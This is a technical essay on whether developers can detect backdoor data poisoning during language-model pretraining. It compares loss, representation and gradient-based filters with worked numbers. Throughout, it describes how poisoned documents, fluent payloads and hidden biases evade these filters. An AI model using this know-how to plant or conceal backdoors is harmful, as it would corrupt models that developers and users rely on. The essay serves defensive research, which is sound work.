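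With only one measurement, differences in the difficulty of the text also make poisoning harder to detect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, an older language model, to score clean and poisoned inputs from several tasks. The median perplexity was 25 for clean exam questions and 233 for clean tweets. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so these two kinds of harmless text differ by about 2.2 nats per token. The poisoned tweets differed from the clean ones by 1.4 nats, and the poisoned exam questions from the clean ones by less than 0.2.

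Image classifiers largely avoid this confusion. With enough training, the loss on any training image, easy or hard, can fall close to zero, so a fixed threshold such as 0.5 means roughly the same for all of them. When a model trains on each document only once, the losses don't converge to a common level. A legal disclaimer might have a loss of 0.3 per token and a page of chat messages a loss of 4, for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

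### Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed phrase

A payload's effect on the loss depends on what the payload is. Souly and colleagues used random tokens. If a vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and each is equally likely, a model can do no better than give each one a probability of 1/200,000, which makes the expected loss ln(200,000), or about 12.2 nats per token. A model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger, but it can't learn which ones, so training on other poisoned documents can't bring the expected loss below 12.2 nats.

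Ordinary text is much easier to predict than random tokens. In a pilot run for K2-V2, a model with only 257 million parameters reached a validation loss of about 2.8 nats. A document that is half ordinary text at 2.8 and half random tokens at 12.2 averages 7.5 nats, or a perplexity of about 1,800, compared with 16 for the ordinary half. A rule that isolates the documents with the lowest loss, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, would rank this one near the end, while a rule that flags high loss would find it immediately, whether or not the model had learned the backdoor.

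Li and colleagues left open how an attacker could keep the loss on poisoned images high without tampering with the training procedure. In language models, an unpredictable payload keeps the loss high without any tampering, but it is also conspicuous. A crude check of how common each word is, which the K2-V2 developers applied to some of their curated sources, might remove such a document before training starts. The best-known evidence that 250 documents are enough therefore comes from a payload that a loss filter would have a good chance of catching.

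The switch from English to German is much harder to see in the loss. The first German word after the trigger is hard to predict, but once the model has read it, the rest is ordinary German, so the backdoor changes the loss almost entirely in the first token or two of the switch. If the loss on that first token falls from 8 nats to 0.5 as the model learns the trigger, the average loss over a 1,000-token document falls by only 0.0075 nats. Clean documents also change language. For example, the K2-V2 corpus includes European Parliament debates in which each document gives the same passage in several languages, in random order.

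A fixed payload in fluent text, such as a false claim about a company, falls between these two cases. Suppose it takes up 20 tokens of a 1,000-token document, and the other 980 have an average loss of 2.8 nats. In the first poisoned documents, the payload is new to the model and its loss is perhaps 4 nats per token, which gives a document average of 2.82. After the model has learned the backdoor, the payload's loss is perhaps 0.1 nats per token and the document average is 2.75. The average loss of a poisoned document therefore starts slightly above that of an ordinary document and ends slightly below it, and both gaps are much smaller than the natural differences between documents.

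The timing also works against the defender. While the backdoor is forming, the loss on the payload looks like the loss on any new information. It becomes suspiciously low only in later documents, after the model has learned the backdoor from earlier ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning has the same delay, but it keeps all its data and has 80 epochs left to repair the damage. In single-epoch pretraining, the model has already trained on the earlier poisoned documents and does not return to them.

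### Filters that look for high loss

Most published text filters flag high perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads badly. This made sense against attacks that inserted rare tokens or garbled sentences, but it works much worse against fluent poison.

Wu, Hong and colleagues published the clearest test in October 2026. They studied attackers who poison benchmark data that developers then train on. They fine-tuned two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, and the attacks succeeded on at least 82% of triggered inputs. They then tried two filters, each allowed to flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter for high input perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks.

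For the other filter, they fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two epochs and ranked the examples by the loss on the output. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking would score 0.5, but this one scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on the three tasks, so nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

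A score of zero means perfect separation in the wrong direction, and the researchers acknowledge that filtering for low loss instead might work. Reversing the output-loss filter would in effect recreate the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning. The conditions suit that step because the model had trained on every example twice and the poisoned examples shared a target, such as the label "negative" for tweets about AI. The experiment shows that a learned backdoor leaves a strong trace in the loss, at least in fine-tuning, but it does not show what the loss looks like the first time a model trains on an example.

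Reversing the perplexity filter has a more basic flaw. In two of the three tasks the trigger was a topic, and the attackers chose examples already about that topic instead of altering inputs. The poisoned tweets had a lower perplexity probably because tweets about AI are easier for GPT-2 to predict than tweets in general, so a filter that removes low-perplexity tweets would also remove unpoisoned tweets about AI.

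Other studies of fine-tuning found the same tendency. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for biased responses an attacker planted and 14.1 for benign ones. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned reasoning traces, the steps a model learns to write before its answer. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

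Fluent poison has low loss because an attacker can have a language model write it, and such text is easier to predict than most human writing. But pretraining corpora now deliberately include a lot of model-written text. About 16% of the K2-V2 pretraining mix, for example, is web documents to which a smaller model appended questions and answers. A filter for unusually predictable text would flag much of this material along with the poison.

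### What developers already log

Pretraining teams watch the loss closely, but as an average over each batch. The K2-V2 developers trained on 12.25 trillion tokens in 1.25 million steps, with 1,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each batch. They tracked the batch loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the size of the weights. Their software restarted training from a saved checkpoint when the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and passed a higher threshold at least once in that window. They required the loss to stay high for the whole window so that a single-step jump would not trigger a restart.

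To study loss spikes afterwards, they measured how unusual each step was:

*z* = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 · MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of recent losses from their median, and the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The developers counted a step as a spike if *z* was above 5. Most spikes fell in the first 40% of training, and the developers link them mainly to the learning rate and optimizer settings.

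A single poisoned document is almost impossible to detect from the average loss of a batch. Suppose all 1,680 tokens of a document are random, with a loss of 12.2 nats per token instead of 2.8. In a batch of 9.8 million tokens, that raises the average loss by 0.0016 nats. If average loss varies by 0.5 nats between sequences, chance alone moves the batch average by about 0.014 nats at every step, nine times as much. Reaching *z* = 5 would take about 45 such documents in the same batch, even though random tokens are the most conspicuous payload possible. A short fluent payload would move the average by a few millionths of a nat.

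The software does compute a loss for every token before it takes the average, though, so a developer could save the values. One number for each of the 6.4 billion web documents in the K2-V2 corpus would take about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving two bytes for every token would take about 25 terabytes, roughly two and a half times the size of the web text. Storing that much would be inconvenient, but the cost would be small compared with that of the training run. Deciding what to look for in the log is harder.

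### Token losses, reference models and groups of documents

Token-level losses would make the gibberish payload obvious, because it would show up as a run of hundreds of tokens near 12 nats in the middle of normal text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a coarse version of this idea to screen documents that a model looks up to answer questions. It splits each text into two parts and compares their perplexities, on the theory that poisoned texts are less consistent. This would probably catch any payload that reads very differently from the text around it.

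Filtering on loss would do little against a fluent payload. A fixed phrase that the model has learned shows up as a short stretch of tokens with almost zero loss, but so does any quotation, license or cookie notice that the model has seen many times. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this. The K2-V2 developers compared whole documents by their overlapping runs of 13 words, which finds pages that are mostly the same but would keep two different pages that share a single sentence.

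A reference model trained only on text of trusted origin could remove much of the confusion about difficulty. For each token, the developer subtracts the loss under the model in training from the loss under the reference model. The difference is small for a page that is hard for both models, but large for a learned payload, which is easy only for the model trained on the poison. For the example 20-token phrase, the difference would be 3.9 nats per token, or 78 nats in total.

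Researchers can isolate the effect of poisoning on loss by training an otherwise identical model without the poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combines many experiments in one pretraining run, tracks the loss on three batches throughout training and compares it with the loss of OLMo-2-1B, which never trained on them. The developer of a new model has no clean version to compare against. A reference model trained on a trusted corpus would see far less text, so the new model would also have lower loss on song lyrics, recent news and anything else missing from that corpus. An older model from the same developer would also be an unreliable reference if its corpus already contained the attacker's documents. Subtracting the reference model's loss narrows the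 search to text that the new model predicts unexpectedly well, but that still leaves many documents to check.

It would also find only the later poisoned documents, since neither model predicts the payload well at first. That might be enough if a person can confirm one of them and search for its wording to find the others, including those the model read earlier. Recall matters much less when the method only has to supply a lead than when it has to filter the data. Undoing the damage would still take a lot of compute. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over 1.25 million steps, one every 5,000 steps, and the signal becomes noticeable at the 150th. To recover a model that has read fewer than 100, the developer has to return to step 500,000 and repeat 250,000 steps, a fifth of the run. Gradient ascent on the documents already found would take much less compute, but it has been shown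 to work only in small classifiers, with hundreds of isolated examples and 20 epochs to unlearn them.

The closest substitute for repeated epochs is a group of similar documents. The payload recurs across 250 poisoned documents, so its loss should fall from one document to the next, much as the loss on a poisoned image falls over successive epochs. This is the sign of fast learning that could still appear in a single pass.

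Average loss per document is too noisy to show the model learning the payload. Suppose a developer has somehow grouped the 250 documents with the fluent payload, and the average losses of documents in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. After subtracting the general decline in loss, the first 125 documents would differ from the last 125 by about 0.08 nats, with a standard error of 0.06. More than one in ten clean groups would show a drop that large by chance, so comparing a million groups would produce over 100,000 false alarms. Token-level losses would show a clear drop, from 4 nats to 0.1 on the same phrase, but only if the developer lined up the right tokens. When the payload varies, as in a change of language, there is no shared phrase to line up.

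The timing is also uncertain. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found, in experiments with gibberish and a switch to French, that sensitivity to poisoning changes with model size and during training. A threshold a developer sets on a small pilot model may therefore not fit the full run, much as the best epoch in *CleanCLIP* shifted with the amount of poison.

A developer might also test a suspicious group by training a small model on it and looking for odd behavior, but this test could miss a backdoor that the group would produce as part of the full corpus. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a small set of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor alone, yet reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model apparently learned from the clean examples which feature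 was the trigger. The developer would therefore need to include the related clean text when training the small model.

All of this assumes that the right documents are grouped together. If the attacker's 250 posts are grouped with 10,000 honest ones from the same forum, they make up 2.4% of the group, and the fall in their loss barely changes the group's average. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to group the poisoned documents by something else they share, such as the activations they produce in the model.

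## Separating poisoned samples by label, representation or gradient

The loss reduces a document to one number, or one number per token. Training produces more information than that, and researchers defending classifiers have searched it for other ways to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Some compare each sample's label with its content. Others examine the network's activations or the gradient each sample produces.

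### Labels that contradict the content

Many attacks on image classifiers add a trigger to a picture of a ship and change its label to "frog". Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, built a defense on that contradiction. It has three stages:

1. The software drops all the labels and trains the main body of the network by self-supervised learning, which means that the training signal comes from the images themselves. The network learns to give similar internal representations to heavily altered copies of the same image.
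2. It freezes the body and trains only the last layers on all the images with their labels. It then ranks the images by loss and treats those with the lowest loss as credible.
3. It fine-tunes the whole network on the credible images with their labels and on the rest without labels.

The method works because training without labels placed the poisoned images among images of their true class in the network's internal space, whereas ordinary training with labels put them in a cluster of their own. A ship with a trigger and the label "frog" then sits among thousands of ordinary ships, so the last layers might give "frog" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A clean ship whose correct label gets a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05. Poisoned images therefore have high loss here, whereas in Anti-Backdoor Learning they have low loss because that network has already learned the trigger.

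The defense can miss some poisoned images as long as very few of them end up in the credible set. It still trains on the other images, but without their labels.

A language model in pretraining has no label that could be wrong in this way. If German follows the trigger in a document, German is the correct answer by definition. A developer can't drop the targets either, because the model would have nothing left to learn from. Next-token prediction is already self-supervised, and the training text contains both the trigger and the payload, so the stage that protects an image classifier would teach a language model the backdoor. Huang and colleagues left attacks on self-supervised learning out of their study.

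Even among images, the contradiction is absent in a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. Every label is correct, so the loss ranking has no conflict to detect. The defense then depends on its first stage, where heavy alterations to each image damage the trigger. The closest equivalent for text would be to paraphrase documents before training, which would probably destroy a trigger made of unusual characters but might preserve one based on topic.

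### Outliers among the activations

A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for an input. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images shift these numbers in a common direction, because training strongly favors amplifying any feature that predicts the label. Their method trains a network on the poisoned data. For each label, it then collects the representations of all images with that label, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction in which they vary most. An image's outlier score is the square of its displacement along that direction. The method deletes the images with the highest scores, removing 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects, and trains a new network from scratch.

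On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, 5% of one class, were enough to make a network assign about 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class. One round of deletion and retraining brought that rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, so the signal seems to exist only after a network has learned the backdoor.

The paper gives a condition under which this must work. Let clean samples follow a distribution with mean μ_D and poisoned samples one with mean μ_W, neither with a variance above σ² in any direction, and let ε be the poisoned share of the mixture. The lemma states that if

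‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along the direction of greatest variance separates the two groups almost perfectly. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it.

The lemma's bound has ε in the denominator because a gap of size Δ between the two means adds ε(1 − ε)·Δ² to the mixture's variance along the line between them. When the poison is rare, even a large gap adds almost no variance, so the direction of greatest variance reflects some ordinary difference between clean samples. At the lemma's bound, the gap adds nearly 6σ², which is enough to stand out.

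The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. Their figures suggest the method works below the bound. When they added planes with a trigger to the birds, the mean representation moved by 6.2. The birds alone had a spread (σ) of about 17 along their widest direction. If 250 of the images were poisoned, the gap between the mean representations of planes and birds was about 130, or just under 8σ. The lemma requires 11σ at that poisoning rate.

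In pretraining, the bound requires a gap far too large to reach. For a language model, ε is the share of documents that are poisoned. Suppose 260 billion tokens include 250 poisoned documents. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones that Souly and colleagues used, ε is 1.6 in a million, and the gap has to be √(6/0.0000016) ≈ 1,900σ. With clean documents of 1,000 tokens, it has to be about 2,500σ. Both are hundreds of times the gap between planes and birds.

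A defender who knew which direction separates poisoned from clean documents would need a much smaller gap than the lemma requires. If scores along that direction were normally distributed, only 1.6 in a million clean documents would lie more than 4.8σ from the mean, so a gap of about 10σ would be enough. The lemma requires a larger gap because the defender doesn't know the trigger and has to search for the direction.

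The obvious remedy is to cluster the documents first and look for outliers within each cluster. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one cluster of 10,000, ε would be 2.5% and the necessary gap about 15σ, which is close to the situation on CIFAR-10. A corpus of 260 million documents has 26,000 clusters of that size. Deleting the 375 highest-scoring documents from each would remove a modest 3.75% of the corpus.

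The defense therefore depends mainly on whether clustering groups the poisoned samples together. In image classification, grouping by label does this because the attacker gives all the poisoned images the target label. An attacker who posts text on the web can write about cooking in one post and football in the next, so clustering by topic would catch only a careless one. If the posts scatter so that a cluster contains only one of them, ε in that cluster is one in 10,000 and the necessary gap is back up to 245σ. Clustering by a model's reaction to the trigger would be better, but the model must first learn the backdoor, and the developer must then run the documents through it again.

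A document's representation is also harder to define than an image's, because a language model produces one vector per token while an image classifier produces one per image. If the developer averages the vectors over a 1,000-token document, a 20-token payload shifts the average by only a fiftieth of the amount it shifts its own tokens' vectors. Examining tokens individually avoids this dilution, but poisoned tokens are an even smaller share of all tokens than poisoned documents are of all documents.

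Clean outliers are another worry. In comments that NeurIPS (2018) published alongside the paper, a reviewer objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether such outliers would fool the algorithm. CIFAR-10 has few of them, but the web is full of phone directories, song lyrics and pages in rare languages, and any of these could dominate the variance of a cluster.

### The gradient of a single sample

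*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to filter fine-tuning data for language models. It scores each example on its own, so it doesn't need to cluster them.

They take the gradient of the output layer, the last matrix *W*, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

*G* = Σ (*p*ₜ − *e*ₜ) · *h*ₜᵀ, summed over the positions *t*.

Here *p*ₜ is the vector of predicted probabilities, *e*ₜ is a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and *h*ₜ is the internal state. The software keeps an eighth of the rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. It divides them by their sum to get shares *q*₁, …, *q*₁₆ and computes the spectral entropy

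*H* = −(Σ *q*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ) / log 16.

*H* is 0 if one direction carries the whole gradient, 0.5 if four directions carry equal shares, and 1 if all 16 do. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones. In their explanation, a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one has to both preserve normal behavior and link the trigger to the payload, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The software sets its threshold in the valley between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if it finds no valley.

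They tested four attacks on four question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B, poisoning 10% of the examples. Without a defense, the attack success rate ranged from 50% to 99.5%. With the filter, it was zero in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The filter caught every poisoned example, and still did when the poisoned share varied from 1% to 90%. On data without any poison, it kept 97.2% of the examples on average, but only 89.4% on WebQA.

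These are strong results, but all the attacks shared one payload, a phrase at the end of the answer that invites the user to click on a link. The formula for *G* suggests a simple reason why this payload is easy to detect. Each position contributes at most one direction, so a two-token answer has a gradient with at most two nonzero singular values and an entropy of at most 0.25. Appending a dozen tokens allows many more directions. If the loss covers only the answer, the score may partly measure answer length. Because every attack added the same phrase, the experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the one that Zhao and colleagues prefer.

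Length would not help separate poisoned documents in pretraining, because a 1,000-token document contributes up to 1,000 directions whether or not it is poisoned, and a 20-token payload adds little to that. Zhao and colleagues write that applying the method to pretraining needs further investigation. The lowest poisoned share they tested, 1%, is far higher than pretraining would involve. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, the distribution of scores would have no second peak, so the software would fall back on its fixed threshold. The best threshold varied between models from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a fixed one might miss poison in one model and flag large amounts of clean text in another.

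The researchers also tested their filter against an attack they designed to evade it, which added extra harmless sentences to the input and put more of the legitimate answer before the payload. The filter still caught every poisoned sample. They note that a stronger attacker could optimize the poisoned text directly for low entropy, which they did not test.

Gradients can also reveal which examples push a model toward a known behavior. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients of 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs and compared each with the gradients of known unsafe answers. They tested the signal on code with security holes, because fine-tuning on such code can make a model misbehave far outside programming. An insecure example scored higher than a matched secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the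 time for a Qwen model. The comparison requires a set of bad outputs. A developer worried about a particular payload could write one, but poisoned web data may carry a payload that nobody thought of.

### Why missed poison matters more than false alarms

Poison is so rare in a web corpus that nearly everything a filter flags is clean. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million and a 1% false-positive rate, at most one flagged document in about 10,000 is poisoned. There are too many flagged documents to check by hand, but filtering can still work despite this low precision, because deleting them all removes only 1% of the clean data.

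However, a filter may remove clean data unevenly. Most of the clean examples that GradSentry removed came from one of its four datasets, and a filter for web text might likewise delete most of the pages in some dialect but no news articles. A developer would want to check what the removed 1% contains.

Recall matters far more. The attack's threshold with the gibberish payload lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the table gives the recall a filter needs at each end of that range.

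| Documents planted | Recall if the attack needs just over 100 | Recall if it needs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | over 50% |
| 2,500 | 96% | over 90% |

Under favorable conditions, a defense can catch most poisoned samples while discarding little clean data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The attacks used no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The same 96% recall would leave 100 of 2,500 poisoned documents, at the edge of the range. The method compares every image with a small set of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. A pretraining team would normally have no confirmed poison, although one lucky find could supply it. Han and colleagues also note that defenses without such examples, including spectral signatures,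 tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

A filter's recall on a benchmark can't be used as its probability of catching poisoned examples in the next attack. GradSentry caught all of the roughly 7,400 poisoned examples in its 16 tests. If each had been an independent trial, that would support a claim of recall above 99.9%. But they all carried the same payload. An attacker's documents usually share a design too, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and an average recall would describe neither outcome.

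### Poison with nothing visible to catch

Poison is hardest to filter when it looks like ordinary data even to a defender who knows about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) came close to this case in fine-tuning. It used a language model with a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion to write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the bias's target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the bias, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and open models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

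The attack survived all 11 defenses the researchers tried, including a control that deletes 10% of the data at random. One defense gave a language model a full description of the attack, including the target and examples, and asked it to remove suspicious answers. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, a rate similar to its false-alarm rate on clean data. The same kind of language-model judge caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset. The researchers also trained a five-class classifier, with one class for clean data, directly on poisoned samples. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the attack's effect for one of the four targets and left an attack success rate of 34% to 56% for the others.

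Paraphrasing every answer was somewhat more effective. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the target Ronald Reagan, the ASR was 78% after random deletion and 24% after paraphrasing, but for the United Kingdom it rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the Reagan result.

Another version had a trigger, in which hints of Reagan in the question raised the model's preference for Catholicism. Half of that dataset was clean. Neither the fully informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the effect.

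This study's test of spectral signatures is limited evidence against the method. After the training data was filtered with it, GPT-4.1 Mini had an ASR between 36% and 78% depending on the target, about the same as after random deletion. But the method looks for a small deviant group, so it could not succeed on a training set that was entirely poisoned. The representations also came from a separate sentence-embedding model, whereas Tran and colleagues took them from the network that had learned the backdoor.

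The success of the attack in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. If that pattern holds at larger scales, someone who controls one document in a million could not use the attack. *Phantom Transfer* shows that careful inspection of the data is not always enough, but it doesn't show that a few hundred posts can get such a payload past inspection and into a pretrained model. The attacks known to work with a constant number of poisoned documents, such as making a model output gibberish after a rare string, are much easier to spot.

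### Poison that depends on the other data

Filtering also relies on the assumption that a document's danger can be detected from the document alone. Clarke and colleagues cast doubt on this with experiments in which clean examples turned harmless-looking poison into a backdoor. In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A fresh Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists for other users added to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

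Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of writing number lists, so the training data can't show which of the two the German belongs to, and the model attributes it to the task. The clean lists have the task without the name, which settles the matter. They write the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full effect, as

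*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for the model's reluctance to attribute the behavior to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

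The experiments are consistent with the formula on the last point. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, the German disappeared. The clean data has to resemble the poison, and a web corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains something similar to almost any document.

GradSentry computes the same score for one sample at fixed weights whether or not the clean lists are in the dataset, but the backdoor forms only when they are. The score might still flag the lists in both cases.

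This may not carry over to pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones for the effect to appear. They also found that more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Web poison in a pretraining run is thousands of times sparser than that. When Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text fourfold, the gibberish backdoor got neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker.

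### Whether a trigger can be hidden in principle

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how far an attacker can stay ahead of the filter. He asks whether poisoned data could plant a backdoor whose triggers work like digital signatures, so that the attacker could produce them at will but nobody else could work out the rule behind them.

The proof uses the attack's own training procedure as a way to learn the trigger. Suppose an attacker has a hidden rule for which inputs count as triggers and plants it by training a model on *m* examples labeled according to the rule. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes the triggers with the same error rates. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

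Kaneko checked this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with inputs that were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker reached 86% to 94% accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted combination of all the positions, both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

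For pretraining, the theorem implies that 250 poisoned documents can only teach a model a rule that someone could also learn from those documents and enough similar text without the trigger. The theorem assumes the defender has already found the 250 documents, which in practice are unmarked among hundreds of millions of others. It covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attackers who optimize their training inputs against a secret key.

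A defender may be able to get the missing examples from the finished model. In another experiment, Kaneko ran an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to set off the payload, and used the model's reactions as labels. For triggers that required one or two strings to appear together, a defender with these labels needed no more examples than one with the true labels. More strings required more examples, and with ten strings most attempts failed within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the payload, which a pretraining team would have to guess. If the search succeeds, the developer can look up the trigger in the corpus, and if the trigger is a fixed string, an exact search finds every document that contains it. No filter that scores documents during the first pass comes close to that recall, but the trigger search can start only once the model has learned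 the backdoor.

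## The compute cost of defenses, from rescoring documents to training many models

Premise 4 is that a defense repeats its per-document work for every document in the run. This is true, but the extra compute ranges from almost none to more than the run itself uses.

Training *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6·*N*·*D* operations. The forward pass, which computes the loss, takes about 2·*N*·*D* of these, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about 4·*N*·*D*, because each layer computes both the gradient for its own weights and the error signal for the layer below. A defense that needs only the loss can skip the backward pass, so it uses about a third of the compute of training on the same tokens.

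| What the developer does | Extra compute, relative to one pretraining run | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the losses that training already computes | almost none | storage only |
| Scores the corpus with an existing model 1% the size | 0.3% | 2 · 0.01*N* · *D* |
| Trains that small model on the corpus, then scores with it | 1.3% | adds 6 · 0.01*N* · *D* |
| Scores the corpus with the finished model | 33% | 2 · *N* · *D* |
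| Computes a gradient for every document with the finished model | 100% | a forward and a backward pass |
| Trains a second time | 100% | 6 · *N* · *D* |
| Trains, scores, deletes what looks bad and trains again | 133% | 2 · *N* · *D* + 6 · *N* · *D* |

Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers among a network's activations, is in the last row. It takes an afternoon on CIFAR-10. The main pretraining stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations. Scoring its corpus once would take about 3.5 × 10²³, or 15 more days on a cluster that took 45 days for that stage. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, one scoring pass would use as much compute as about 30 Olmo 3 runs.

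The small model makes repeated passes practical. Anti-Backdoor Learning trains on every image for 20 epochs before it isolates any. Doing that with a model 1% the size of the main one would add about 20% to pretraining compute, and five epochs would add 5%. The developer could then filter the corpus before the main run. Premise 2 therefore doesn't rule out using loss dynamics, because a developer can collect them on a smaller model. It is unclear whether that model would learn the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million parameters or more, trained on at most about 40 tokens per parameter. A model 1% the size of their largest would have 130 million parameters and train on 2,000 tokens per parameter in each epoch, far outside that range.

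### A filter with a known target

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurement of how much compute filtering takes in practice. To keep knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed the relevant documents from a corpus of about 550 billion tokens. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents, and a small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, checked the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the operations in training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

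Without the keyword search, the classifier would have to read every document and would use roughly 10% of the training compute instead of 0.83%. That share shrinks as models grow, because the filter's compute depends only on the number of tokens, while training compute also rises with the number of parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, a full scan with the same classifier would add about 2% to the training compute.

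After filtering, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. A language model drew the filter's keywords from over 24,000 example documents, and the researchers could tolerate removing too much, about 8% of the pretraining documents in the stricter version. A developer worried about an unknown trigger has no such examples, so this kind of filter is limited more by a lack of information than by compute.

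### Scoring documents while the model trains

The obvious way to get a separate gradient for each document is to run a separate backward pass for each one, which is very slow because training software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to avoid this.

Their aim was to measure how much each training document contributes to a model's performance. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result among the participants, by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. Computing it directly for training data means retraining the model on many subsets. In-Run Data Shapley instead divides the credit for each gradient step and adds up the steps. If a step is small, the credit for document *z* at step *t* is approximately

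credit = η*ₜ* · ∇ℓ(validation text) · ∇ℓ(*z*),

where η*ₜ* is the learning rate and the two gradients are multiplied as a dot product. Credit is positive if training on *z* lowers the loss on the validation text, a set of examples that the developer chose beforehand.

The trick is to get the dot product without ever building the gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input *a* and the error signal *b* at its output. The dot product of two such gradients simplifies to

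(*a*₁ ⊗ *b*₁) · (*a*₂ ⊗ *b*₂) = (*a*₁ · *a*₂)(*b*₁ · *b*₂).

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each gradient has almost 17 million entries, but computing the right-hand side takes only two dot products of length 4,096. A document has many positions, so the software sums over pairs of positions. Ordinary training already computes all the *a* and *b* vectors, so when the developer adds the validation text to the batch, one backward pass gives the credit for every document in the batch.

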